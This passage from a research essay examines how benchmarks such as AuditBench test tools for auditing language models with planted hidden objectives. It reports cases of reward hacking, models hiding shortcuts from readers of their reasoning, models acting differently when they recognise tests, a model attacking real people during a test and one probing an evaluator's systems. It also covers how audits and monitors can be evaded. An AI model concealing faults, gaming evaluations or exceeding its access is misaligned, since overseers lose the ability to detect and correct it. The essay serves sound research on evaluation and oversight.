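R is how reliably the model shows the planted behaviour. Each V is a quality worth preserving, such as general knowledge, chat quality or natural reasoning, and b is its lowest acceptable value. Training for all of these at once is expensive and unstable. But the original model lacks only the planted behaviour and already meets the other conditions, so Wang and colleagues first train for R alone and then average the trained model's weights with the original's, as they did to repair damaged organisms.

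One of their medical models had learned to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients. As they merged it with more of the original model, its scores rose from 0.82 to 0.97 for medical accuracy and from 0.91 to 1.0 for natural reasoning. The bias appeared as often as before when the trained model made up 80% of the average, but too rarely to be useful at 60%. For each of the three biases they planted, a merged model had the best combined score.

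Mixing in general chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The models picked up the style of the added data, using bulleted lists in 11.1% of their solutions, versus 1.5% for the original. Their activations already looked almost perfectly natural without mixing, so there was little to improve. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing unless there is another reason for it, while Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without removing the planted behaviour.

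The advice may differ because the two groups used different training data. Minder and colleagues were repairing models trained on tens of thousands of documents about one topic. Wang and colleagues trained only on the final answers to medical questions, including questions without the trigger, to which the model should respond normally. A designer can measure the traces first and mix in other data only if there are traces to remove.

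### Side effects in plain sight

An auditor may not need white-box tools to notice that a model has had unusual training. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding differences between models from their answers alone. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between the two models' answers to the same prompt, and a program groups similar differences across 1,000 real user prompts. Another language model then summarizes each group. The other method passes the answers through a sparse autoencoder and looks for features more common in one model's answers.

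They scored each proposed difference on 500 new pairs of answers:

frequency = pairs in which the behaviour appears / all pairs,

accuracy = pairs in which the right model shows it / pairs in which it appears.

A finding's accuracy and frequency can differ widely. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the finding that it gave harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 pairs). An auditor who ranked findings by frequency might overlook this important one.

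The simple method was about as accurate as the more elaborate autoencoder method, and its descriptions were easier to use. For example, it described a model as organizing information in tables, while the autoencoder method described an increase in vertical bars and hyphens. Only the simple method detected that the risky-advice model's answers had become shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

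Both methods failed to find the planted behaviour in a model that researchers had trained to assume, without being told, that its user was a woman. They reported instead that its answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive. These were real differences, but side effects of the fine-tuning. The model never stated its assumption in answering these prompts, and few of the prompts gave it an opportunity. The methods had therefore picked up signs of the fine-tuning without identifying the behaviour it was meant to plant. This result would count as a success in a test where auditors only have to pick out the altered model.

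Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, an older Google model, without knowing of any particular difference between them. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older one's. The difference arose in ordinary development, and anyone can check it without an answer key. But a wrong goal that hasn't yet affected any answers can't be checked so easily.

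### Could planted faults be harder to find?

Damage from planting can also hinder an auditor. When Wang and colleagues reran two of the white-box tools on 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, the logit lens worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. Its success correlated with general knowledge (0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). A badly damaged model may process language in a way that the tool can no longer decode. If so, the tool might work better on an undamaged model with a natural fault.

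Wang and colleagues had an agent audit 163 of their own medical models three times each, with mixed results. Models with a racial bias revealed more about it when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but models with a gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their chat quality. Wang and colleagues present these only as correlations, and the training recipe could be influencing both how much performance a model keeps and how much it reveals.

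For an agent that could only talk to the models, success was best predicted by whether a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). These models had been trained only on which answer to give, not to be open or secretive about their reasons, so whatever they wrote before answering came from the original model's habits. In this respect they are more like models with naturally occurring faults than AuditBench's models are.

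AuditBench's concealment training deliberately removes this kind of evidence. A developer has no reason to do that to a chatbot with an accidental fault, so the hardest AuditBench models may reveal less under questioning than such a chatbot would. If so, the low success rates on those models underestimate how often an audit would find an accidental fault.

How overly pessimistic the estimate is depends on what a model can report about itself. Before concealment training, AuditBench's transcript-trained models confessed far less often than its document-trained ones. A model with a natural proxy objective would probably be more like the transcript-trained models, since its developers could hardly have written documents about a fault they didn't know about. Such a model would offer little evidence for concealment training to remove.

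This argument applies to questioning a model, but not to examining its activations. A planted model can be unrealistically secretive in conversation while its activations still reveal its training data. Whether a planted fault is too easy or too hard to find therefore depends partly on the tool, and a benchmark could underrate questioning and overrate white-box tools on the same model.

### Faults that arose in training

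One way to settle these doubts is to test the same tools on faults that nobody planted but whose cause is known. Such cases are rare, but two AI companies have described cases that nearly qualify.

In 2025, Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating at a task. Researchers fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents about reward hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat. Around the time it began cheating successfully in more than 2% of episodes in a training step, misalignment rose on all six of the researchers' evaluations for other kinds of bad behaviour.

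This fault is only partly natural, because the documents helped the model develop it. But the reinforcement learning did not directly train the wider misbehaviour, whereas AuditBench trained each model to show a particular fault. For comparison, researchers can audit copies of the model from before and after the cheating began, as well as a model from a second training run that used the same environments but discouraged cheating. An auditor who reports the same problem in all of them hasn't detected the effect of reward hacking.

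The other case began as a mistake. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. At the start of training, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them. By the end, the figure was 36.4%. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. If that means the model took 26% more shortcuts, the number it took silently rose about fourfold, since

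1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1.

In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model mentioned cheating at about the same rate throughout. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating in the other run. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as a reason Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

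The accident was in effect unintended concealment training, which makes AuditBench's version look less artificial. It was also much milder, since Google's model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, while models given AuditBench's strongest concealment training almost never confessed. The comparison is loose, because mentioning a shortcut while working is different from confessing to an interrogator, but it suggests that a benchmark should include models with partial concealment as well as models that confess freely and models that almost never do.

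However, knowing the cause of a behaviour doesn't identify every instance of it. Google could identify the penalty as the reason the model didn't mention its shortcuts, but it still needed some way to recognize them. If it relied on features of the solutions, its count would miss any shortcut without those features. When researchers plant a behaviour, they at least know what they tried to teach.

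Both cases are also specification gaming, which gives a developer more clues than goal misgeneralization does, since a cheating program contains code the developer can inspect. Testing a tool on these cases can show whether it still works when nobody has written documents or transcripts to install the fault, but not how often it would miss a proxy objective. Two cases would be too few to estimate a miss rate anyway.

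The recorded cases also do not represent the faults that remain hidden. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than any current model can, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet. Such control could help a model hide a fault from anyone who reads its reasoning.

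Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines. With measurements like these, researchers could let a fault develop under realistic training and trace it to its cause, so they may not have to wait for more faults to appear by accident or write them into the data. They would still have to choose which trait to measure, so the framework is more likely to help explain faults that someone already suspects than to reveal new ones.

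## Can the benchmark be gamed?

An auditor who knew AuditBench's list of 14 behaviours could beat every tool in the benchmark without examining any model. The benchmark accepts ten guesses per audit, and each behaviour appears in four of the 56 models. An auditor who always guessed the same ten of the 14 behaviours would succeed in 71% of audits (10/14), while the best tool succeeded in 58.0%.

The benchmark can be gamed without anyone meaning to cheat. People who build auditing tools learn what the benchmark contains by testing on it, and the answers may be in an AI auditor's training data. The model being audited can also distort the result if it recognizes the test and behaves better than it otherwise would.

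### Fitting a tool to one suite

Auditing tools take a lot of trial and error to tune. Steering, for example, has too little effect if it is weak and makes a model incoherent if it is strong. Sheshadri and colleagues tried nine steering strengths, 11 thresholds for filtering sparse autoencoder output and 15 for the logit lens. They chose the settings using 12 development models, which covered six behaviours, rather than the whole suite.

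The reported averages include the 12 development models, so tuning on those models could affect some results more than others. If tuning raised a tool's success by 20 percentage points on those models but not on the others, its average over all 56 would rise by 12/56 × 20, or about 4 points. Scaffolded text completion beat ordinary chat by 22.5 points, so a tuning effect of that size would explain only a small part of its lead.

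The white-box tools' gain of about 7 points on document-trained models with supervised concealment training is less secure. Six of the 14 models in that group were development models, so a 16-point improvement on those six alone would produce the entire gain. But the matching group of transcript-trained models also contained six development models, and the white-box tools made almost no difference there. Sheshadri and colleagues publish results for every model, so anyone could recalculate the averages without the 12 development models.

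Even the other 44 models are not a fully independent test. Twelve have the same behaviours as the development models. All 44 come from the same Llama model, play the same fictional chatbot, and were trained on data from the same pipelines. A tool that relied on an artifact of those pipelines could do well on all 44 and fail on a model from another source.

Repeated attempts add luck to the score. Suppose someone tries 50 versions of a tool, all of which truly succeed 40% of the time. A full run of AuditBench gives each version 896 audits, so if the audits are independent, the standard error of its score is

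√(0.4 × 0.6 / 896) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

The best of the 50 scores will then be about 3.7 points too high on average. On the 12 development models alone, with 192 audits per version, it will be about 8 points too high. The 2016 causal competition avoided this by banning repeat submissions. Running more audits reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if a version has won by fitting peculiarities of the suite.

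The training recipe can introduce such peculiarities. For example, a bug made AuditBench's KTO models invent the user's next message. An auditor who knew that a model had been trained with KTO still would not have known which behaviour it was hiding. But if the task had been to separate faulty models from clean ones, and the clean controls had not been trained with KTO, a program that looked only for invented messages could have scored very well, much as sorting by variance did on simulated causal graphs.

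### Answers in the training data

Human auditors can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent partly because it starts each audit with no memory of the last. A later version of the agent loses this advantage if its developer trains it on text that contains the answers.

That text is easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and auditing software, and their paper lists all 14 behaviours. The paper also reprints the fictional account of the Oxford study behind the older model that exploits its grader, including the detail about adding chocolate to recipes. An auditor that had read the account might recognize that model from one strange recipe.

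Nobody seems to have reported that leaked answers changed a score on either test. One result is weak evidence that they didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely exposed the older model's objective without the white-box tool that explains a model's activity in words, although descriptions of the older model had been public since 2025. But Sonnet had to produce evidence of what the older model knew, so remembering the answer might not have been enough.

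The lack of reported cases is not very reassuring, because few people appear to have looked. Developers do take the general problem seriously. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on contamination and "Goodharting", which means raising a score until it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure.

A leak would be detectable if researchers planted new behaviours with the old recipe and kept them secret. Suppose an auditing model from before AuditBench's release finds 40% of both the published and the secret behaviours, while a later one finds 60% of the published behaviours and 50% of the secret ones. The ten-point gain on the secret behaviours probably reflects better auditing, and the additional ten points on the published ones would suggest a leak. This comparison assumes that, without a leak, both sets would have become easier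 to find at the same rate, so it would need a good number of behaviours in each.

Targets can also learn from published material. Petri 2.0, a later version of the automated auditing program, came with 181 public seed instructions. A model trained on them might recognize the corresponding scenarios, though again there is no direct evidence that this has happened.

### Models that recognize a test

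Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can appear in its answer or written reasoning, or only in its internal activity (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). This matters for an audit only if it changes the model's behaviour. A model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested is evaluation-invariant, and its audits remain informative however strongly it suspects a test.

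The suspicion of being tested is now very common. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described results from its pre-release testing of models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a figure also reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The technical report behind the findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

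The 96% doesn't show how well Mythos 5.2 can tell a test from real work. If it has the same thought in a share r of real tasks, then having the thought multiplies the odds that it is in a test by

0.96 / r.

The thought is almost worthless as a clue if r is 90% and nearly conclusive if r is 1%. Models do sometimes suspect real users: two older Claude models voiced suspicion of a test about 1% of the time when given harmful requests that real people had sent to a chatbot (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, 2026).

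There is some evidence that the newest models also act on what they recognize. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that when one added line told models their environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one scenario obviously designed to tempt the model, and the models were told about the test, which is different from noticing it themselves. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most other scenarios of this kind, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws.

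A change of that size would make an auditor much less likely to see any cheating. If a model cheats in 34% of conversations, the chance that ten independent conversations contain no cheating is 0.66¹⁰, or under 2%. If recognizing the audit lowers the rate to 7%, the chance is 0.93¹⁰, or 48%. The detection rate measured on planted models that don't react to tests could therefore be much higher than the rate for models that do.

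Anthropic has tried to measure how often models' awareness of being tested affects their choices, using an AI investigator with interpretability tools. In 43% of audit transcripts from Mythos 5.2, a judge found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the model was hiding bad behaviour, behaving worse because it thought the situation wasn't real, or doing something harmless.

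Suspecting that a situation is simulated can make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) simulated the incident repeatedly and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. An auditor who discarded every transcript in which the model seemed to think that nothing was real would have excluded this incident. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in such transcripts as important evidence.

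### Measuring how realistic an audit looks

Kissane and colleagues measure realism by whether an audit can pass for real use. They show an AI judge two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask it to pick out the audit. They repeat this with many real transcripts and calculate

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks wrongly / all pairs.

A judge that couldn't tell the two kinds of transcript apart would be wrong about half the time. Asking about pairs has an advantage over asking whether a single transcript looks real, because a general tendency to be suspicious affects both transcripts in a pair. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts one at a time, it confidently labelled some genuine coding sessions as tests.

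Kissane and colleagues' main experiment used five scenarios in which a program had a bug, one of its tests was impossible to pass, and the user had told the model not to change the tests. Petri normally generates everything the model sees, including the code, but the researchers gave it a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt, such as a real bug from a widely used plotting package. Across 50 audits, the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The comparison transcripts all came from one researcher's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so they represent only a small part of real work.

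The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Perhaps the model doesn't adjust its behaviour to tests, or does so only when it is nearly certain of its situation. In the second case, 32.8% may still be too low to make a difference, or 4.6% may already be high enough to make one.

Real materials also don't make an implausible scenario convincing. In a scenario where a model learns of its coming shutdown and has a chance to prevent it, the win rate stayed near zero with the library alone. It reached 15.0% when the researchers instead made the instructions more detailed and realistic, and 19.3% when they did both. Judges are generally suspicious of drama, and Sonnet 4.5 often mistook real but harmful conversations for tests. This is a problem for auditors, because the situations they most want to examine are often dramatic.

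### Refining scenarios and continuing real ones

In September 2026, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*) tried using the target model, the one under test, to critique its own audit. Before each step, the auditor drafts four actions. A separate copy of the target criticizes whatever looks artificial, the auditor revises each draft twice, and another copy picks the most convincing version in a knockout contest. For coding audits, they also ran the target inside a real agent program such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools matched ordinary use. The table gives the realism win rates.

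| Model under test | Ordinary audits | With criticism and revision | Ordinary coding audits | Inside a real agent program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

In coding audits, the two methods together worked better than either alone. Most of the scores are still low, and they may make the revised audits look better than they are, because copies of the same model chose the most convincing actions and judged the finished transcripts. A method can raise such a score by matching the judge's preferences. However, voiced suspicion of a test also fell, which makes it less likely that the gain is only an artefact of the judge.

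Revision made the audits drift from what they were meant to test, most of all with GPT-5.5. Only 9% of its criticisms took the scenario's purpose into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 wrote the criticisms instead, the audits of GPT-5.5 stayed closer to their purpose. The gain in realism persisted among audits that had not drifted.

The revised audits also produced different behaviour. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse openly harmful requests in ordinary audits, but it went along with similar harm when the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behaviour than before, because much of its earlier bad behaviour had been drastic, unrequested action, such as emailing a regulator, and the calmer scenarios no longer provoked it. So if a fault disappears in a more realistic audit, the model may no longer detect that it is being tested, or the auditor may no longer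 be creating the situation that triggers the fault.

Extra computing power can also go into longer audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their method with audits that used a similar amount of computing power but had 235 turns, spread over several branches, instead of 30. The worst branches showed more concerning behaviour than the revised audits but looked less realistic. The longer search may well be better for a planted model that doesn't change its behaviour when tested.

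Lim and Neo (*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, November 2026) take a recording of a real coding session, cut it at a natural point, and let an AI auditor play the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges. In one scenario, the model's password fails, but a colleague's is in a nearby file. In another, the file the model needs to edit is locked. In the third, the user only asks questions and never requests a change. Running all three scenarios on 100 sessions with three models produced 900 audits.

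Lim and Neo measured realism on 90 of the 900 audits, which continued ten of the original sessions. These audits had a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for audits of the same scenarios that the auditor built from scratch. The model seemed unsure whether it was in a test in five of the 900 audits and in one of the 100 untouched sessions. It never said outright in any of the audits that it was being tested.

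This is the most convincing realism result so far, but the method has a built-in advantage because the judge saw the real opening as well as the invented continuation, so much of each transcript was bound to look genuine. Which session an audit continued accounted for 92% of the variation in the scores. A model under test needs to notice only one false detail near the end to suspect a test. Kimi K3, for instance, remarked that an identifier the auditor had invented looked like a "fake mocked value".

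Continuing real sessions may also work better for some faults than for others. The scenarios brought out unwanted actions in between 1% and 94% of audits, depending on the model and scenario, but Lim and Neo knew what they were looking for. Someone searching for an unknown proxy objective would have to find a session that could lead naturally to a situation where the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions, and such situations may be rare in ordinary work.

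### A realistic scenario needs a realistic model

None of these methods makes a planted fault more natural. Whether the fault leaves the same evidence as a real one depends on how the model was made. If narrow fine-tuning has left traces of its subject in the model's activations, a white-box tool can read them just as easily when the test perfectly imitates real work. The scenario still matters because it determines whether the model acts as it would in use. Even a fault that arose in ordinary training may never show in a clumsy test if the model recognizes the test and behaves well.

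In AuditBench's synthetic documents, researchers discover the planted behaviour during evaluations, and for its transcripts, Sheshadri and colleagues told Claude that it was in an auditing game. Both methods therefore teach a model to misbehave during evaluations, which is when a model that games its tests would behave well. More realistic scenarios might make no difference to models trained this way, or might even make their faults harder to bring out, but we would learn little from either result about a model that hides its fault from evaluators.

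Researchers could also train a model to show its planted fault only when it sees no sign of a test. They would then have to check that the fault appears without those signs and disappears with them, since a fault that always appeared would be too easy to catch and one that never appeared would leave nothing to find. They would also choose which signs the model reacts to, and a real model may react to others.

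### What the defences cost

The simplest defence against tool builders who know the suite is to keep its answers secret. For white-box tools, this means keeping the models secret too, because anyone with the weights can compare them with the original Llama and make as many attempts as they like. The organizers would then have to run every tool themselves, which would take 896 audits per tool for a suite the size of AuditBench.

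The answers also have to be kept secret from AI agents. During one misconfigured cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt triggered a security alert, and no information leaked. An auditing agent that can run code might similarly find the answer file before it detects the planted fault.

A secret suite is harder for others to check. Because AuditBench's models are public, Kane and colleagues were able to discover that several of the Qwen versions showed their behaviour too weakly. With sealed models, outsiders would have to trust the organizers to find such problems. Publishing everything after a round would allow these checks but make that set of models much less useful for later rounds.

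Limiting submissions reduces the role of luck but penalizes honest mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues needed several rounds of filtering to make the output of some white-box tools usable. With a single attempt, a bug would make a good idea look bad. Public development models let builders fix such bugs before they submit, provided that the secret models differ from them in substance.

Using new models in each round makes old answers useless, but new behaviours planted with an old recipe still carry that recipe's artefacts. A new recipe removes those artefacts but may also change how hard the behaviours are to find, so a rise in the best score from 40% to 50% could mean better tools or easier models. Running the previous winning auditing agent on the new models would help distinguish these explanations, but the developer may have withdrawn the model that agent was built on.

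## How should a benchmark be designed and scored?

Deference to users is the AuditBench behaviour closest to goal misgeneralization, so it makes a useful design example. Sheshadri and colleagues trained this behaviour into their models directly. A designer could instead let it develop as the coin agent's goal did, by choosing training data in which agreeing with the user earns the same reward as being accurate.

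### Planting one proxy

A benchmark designer might start with a chatbot whose weights are public and train it by reinforcement learning on four-option multiple-choice questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In half the episodes, the user suggests an answer, and a share α of these suggestions are wrong. A model that always copies the suggestion gets an average reward of 1 − α there, so when α = 0 it gets the same reward as a model that always answers correctly. The other half contain no suggestion, so the model can do well in them only by working out the answer. Those episodes preserve its ability to answer correctly, without which a later mistake would not count as goal misgeneralization.

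The questions have to be hard enough that the starting model often gets them wrong. If it could already answer them all, it would earn full reward from the beginning and nothing would push it towards copying.

For the clean controls, she uses the same questions and the same amount of training, but a random number generator picks each suggestion from the four options. The suggestion then gives no information about the right answer, so copying it earns only 0.25 on average. A detector that only recognizes models trained on quiz questions will flag both groups equally often. This protects the benchmark's construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure, which is the ability to detect a wrong goal and not just signs of fine-tuning.

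The two groups may still differ in skill, because the controls can't earn anything extra by copying and may learn to answer better. The designer can check this by trying to tell the groups apart using only their accuracy on questions without suggestions. If this simple test works, a sophisticated detector might be relying on the same difference, just as detectors in Pan and colleagues' benchmark might have relied on network size.

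Next she has to find out which goal each model learned. She collects questions that the finished model answers correctly ten times out of ten without help, then asks them again with a wrong suggestion. Before looking at any results, she could decide that a model is faulty if it adopts the wrong suggestion at least 50% of the time and clean if it does so at most 5% of the time. A planted model that adopts it 70% of the time would then count as faulty, and a control that does so 3% of the time would count as clean. Pan and colleagues left ambiguous agents out of their benchmark, but a half-learned proxy is a plausible real fault, and dropping models that have one makes detectors look better. She can report results for models between the two thresholds separately.

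The benchmark's designer should also repeat each training run with several random seeds. Szablewski and colleagues found little difference between three orderings of the same training data, but they tested only one quirk, which their tools mostly failed to identify. Their training data also specified the quirk, whereas in the deference design the goal the model learns may depend on chance, so a single run might produce no fault.

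### What to vary

α is the share of training episodes that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. At α = 0, no episode does, but at 1% or 10%, the training data contain evidence against the proxy that an auditor who can search them could find. Varying α therefore tests auditors under different amounts of evidence. It probably also changes how strongly the model learns the proxy, so the designer needs a separate way to control that strength.

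A benchmark designer can weaken a planted behaviour after training by averaging the model's weights with those of the original model. If the planted training is stored in an adapter, Wang and colleagues note that this only requires multiplying one scaling setting by q, the planted model's share of the average. A single training run can then produce a range of strengths. She still has to measure each version, because the behaviour's strength isn't proportional to q.

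Testing at several strengths gives the dose-response curve that Karavani and colleagues wanted from simulations. One tool might detect deference once the model copies 30% of wrong suggestions, while another detects it only at 70%, and a test at one strength could miss the difference. Szablewski and colleagues matched strength across recipes but did not vary it within a quirk. Their stronger quirks seemed easier to read, but they also differed in subject, so strength may not have been the reason.

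They also made two checks that a designer could copy. First, they measured how often each quirk appeared on unrelated prompts. The average was 0.14%, and the rate was never more than 1.0%. Second, they gave each model's ordinary answers to an investigator that knew nothing about the quirk. The investigator learned too much from the answers of some document-trained submarine models, so they left those models out of their main comparison of white-box tools.

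A benchmark should vary its planting recipe because a single way of generating data can favour one kind of method. Causal inference needed more than the IHDP dataset for the same reason. Adding models trained on transcripts and documents improves external validity, or how well results hold outside the test conditions. It also reduces construct validity somewhat, because a model that learned deference from stories about itself has not misgeneralized anything. In the 2016 causal inference competition, good methods did well in nearly every setting, so dropping a few settings would have made little difference. AuditBench's results depend so heavily on the recipe that a designer can't leave recipes out in the same way.

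A benchmark could include models with no, partial and strong concealment of the planted goal. A model that readily confesses gives an auditor ideal conditions, which critics had already objected to in the causal competitions. Strong concealment makes the planted fault harder to detect but less like an accidental one, so results should be reported separately for each level.

A benchmark needs at least two base models, since tools that work on one may not work on another. It should also report results both with and without letting auditors compare the planted model with the original. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results with this comparison, but they point out that many of the most advanced models have no natural reference model. The comparison also changed which recipes looked hard. For the Italian food quirk, activation oracles scored about the same on every recipe without the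 original model, but their scores varied widely between recipes with it.

Two strengths, three recipes, three levels of concealment and two base models make 36 combinations, or 108 models with three seeds each, for one proxy. A designer with many proxies can use only a few of the combinations for each proxy, and rotate them so that every recipe and every level of concealment occurs with many proxies. She won't be able to estimate every interaction between these factors, but she can include many more proxies with the same number of models.

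### Keeping a recipe back

TrojAI, a research programme run by a US intelligence agency, tested detectors for hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports that in most rounds, participants received labelled clean and poisoned models to build a detector, which the organizers evaluated on separate test and holdout models. The paper's detector is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. Such a detector learns whatever separates the labelled groups, which could be the trigger or a by-product of planting it.

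Holding out individual models tests whether a detector works on new models from the same source, but other sources may be much harder. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says that techniques that worked on image models often failed on language models, and that moving to a new domain took the teams significant work. The designer of the deference benchmark should therefore keep an entire recipe out of the public development set, and preferably have another team create it. If detection falls from 60% on the public recipes to 35% on the held-out one, the likely explanations are that tool builders fitted their tools to the public recipes or that the new recipe is harder. Running plain chat on both sets would help to tell which.

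No recipe offers a high degree of control, realism and reproducibility at the same time.

| Source of the fault | Control | Realism | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts or documents | High, since the designer writes the behaviour | Low, since the data can leave traces and the model learns the fault directly | High with public weights and data |
| Rewards that fit two goals, as in the deference design | Medium, since the designer sets α but training decides the goal | Medium, since the reward is correct but the training is narrow | Medium, since seeds may produce different goals |
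| Altered examples within a model's original training | Medium, since the quirk competes with other lessons | Fairly high | Low, since it needs published training data and more computing power |
| Training on another planted model's answers | Medium, since the copy may be weak | Low in its origin, though it may leave fainter traces | High with public models |
| An accident in ordinary training | Low, since nobody chose the fault or knows its full extent | Highest | Low, since cases are few and companies hold most of the models |

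A suite can combine several rows. Cheap fine-tuned models can make up most of it, and a smaller group of more realistic models can be used to check whether the ranking of tools stays the same.

### Noticing a fault and naming it

Each audit should end with a probability that the model is faulty and, if the auditor suspects a fault, one description of the model's objective. The probability and the description should be scored separately. Suppose an auditor flags 70 of 100 models with planted faults but correctly names the objective in only 40 of those 70. For the 30 models flagged without a correct objective, a developer would know to delay release and investigate but would not know what to fix. Reporting only the 40% would count these 30 models as complete failures, while reporting only the 70% would count them as solved.

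A detector's description of what a model learned is harder to score than whether it flagged the model, because the model may have learned something slightly different from what the designer intended. The score used with the hidden-rule models that Wang and colleagues retrained avoids this problem. An agent infers a model's rule and predicts the model's decisions in new cases, and the score is the share of predictions that are correct.

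The same method would work for deference. The auditor predicts the model's answers to new questions, including some with wrong suggestions. If the model copies 70% of wrong suggestions, an auditor who has identified the proxy can predict copying and be right on 70% of those questions, while one who thinks the model is simply accurate will be right on at most 30%. Questions with correct suggestions shouldn't count, because both auditors make the same prediction. The model may instead have learned to trust any answer in its prompt, including one quoted from a website. An auditor who noticed this would score better on new questions with quoted answers, even if the designer hadn't noticed it.

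An auditor may predict a model's behavior well from a list of its habits without understanding the goal that connects them. The test questions therefore need to include unfamiliar situations in which the goal and the list would lead to different answers.

### Why clean controls matter

Suppose a developer audits 1,000 models, 5% of which are faulty. The auditor catches half of the faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones.

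| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Clean | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Only 25 of the 120 flags are right, or 21%. In general, with a share p of faulty models, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f,

share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

A suite without clean controls, such as AuditBench, contains only the first row of the table. It would give this auditor a score of 50%, and it couldn't distinguish them from an auditor who got the same score but flagged only 1% of clean models, even though 72% of the second auditor's flags would be right.

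A benchmark needs hundreds of clean models as controls to show that an auditor's false-alarm rate is low. If an auditor examines 20 clean models and flags none, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Showing that it is below about 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms. Auditing one clean model 300 times is not a substitute, because other clean models may have traits that mislead the auditor even if that one does not.

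The controls should have some harmless odd habits too, as the benign models did in the sabotage and sandbagging games, because auditors will find many such habits in real models. A "clean" control may still have a fault that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models can pick up exploitable shortcuts on their own, such as always associating cows with grass. If an auditor finds a genuine fault in a control, the benchmark should not automatically count it as a false alarm. After the round, the organizers can investigate each flagged control and report the number of false alarms before and after correction. They should also check some unflagged controls for faults the auditors missed, because otherwise the corrections can only raise the auditors' scores.

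Half the models in a benchmark can be faulty even if few real ones are, because the detection rate s is estimated only from faulty models and the false-positive rate f only from sound ones. The share of flags that are correct depends on p, the proportion of models that are faulty, so the designer has to recalculate it for a value of p that seems realistic.

### Scoring confidence

For auditors, the equivalent of interval coverage is whether about 80% of the models they call "80% likely to be faulty" are faulty. This matters because a developer will act differently on a hunch than on a near-certainty. An auditor could be accurate but badly overconfident, as BART was in 2016.

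Taylor and colleagues required auditors in their sandbagging game to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model. A rule like this gives a clear winner but treats 51% and 99% on a benign model as the same mistake.

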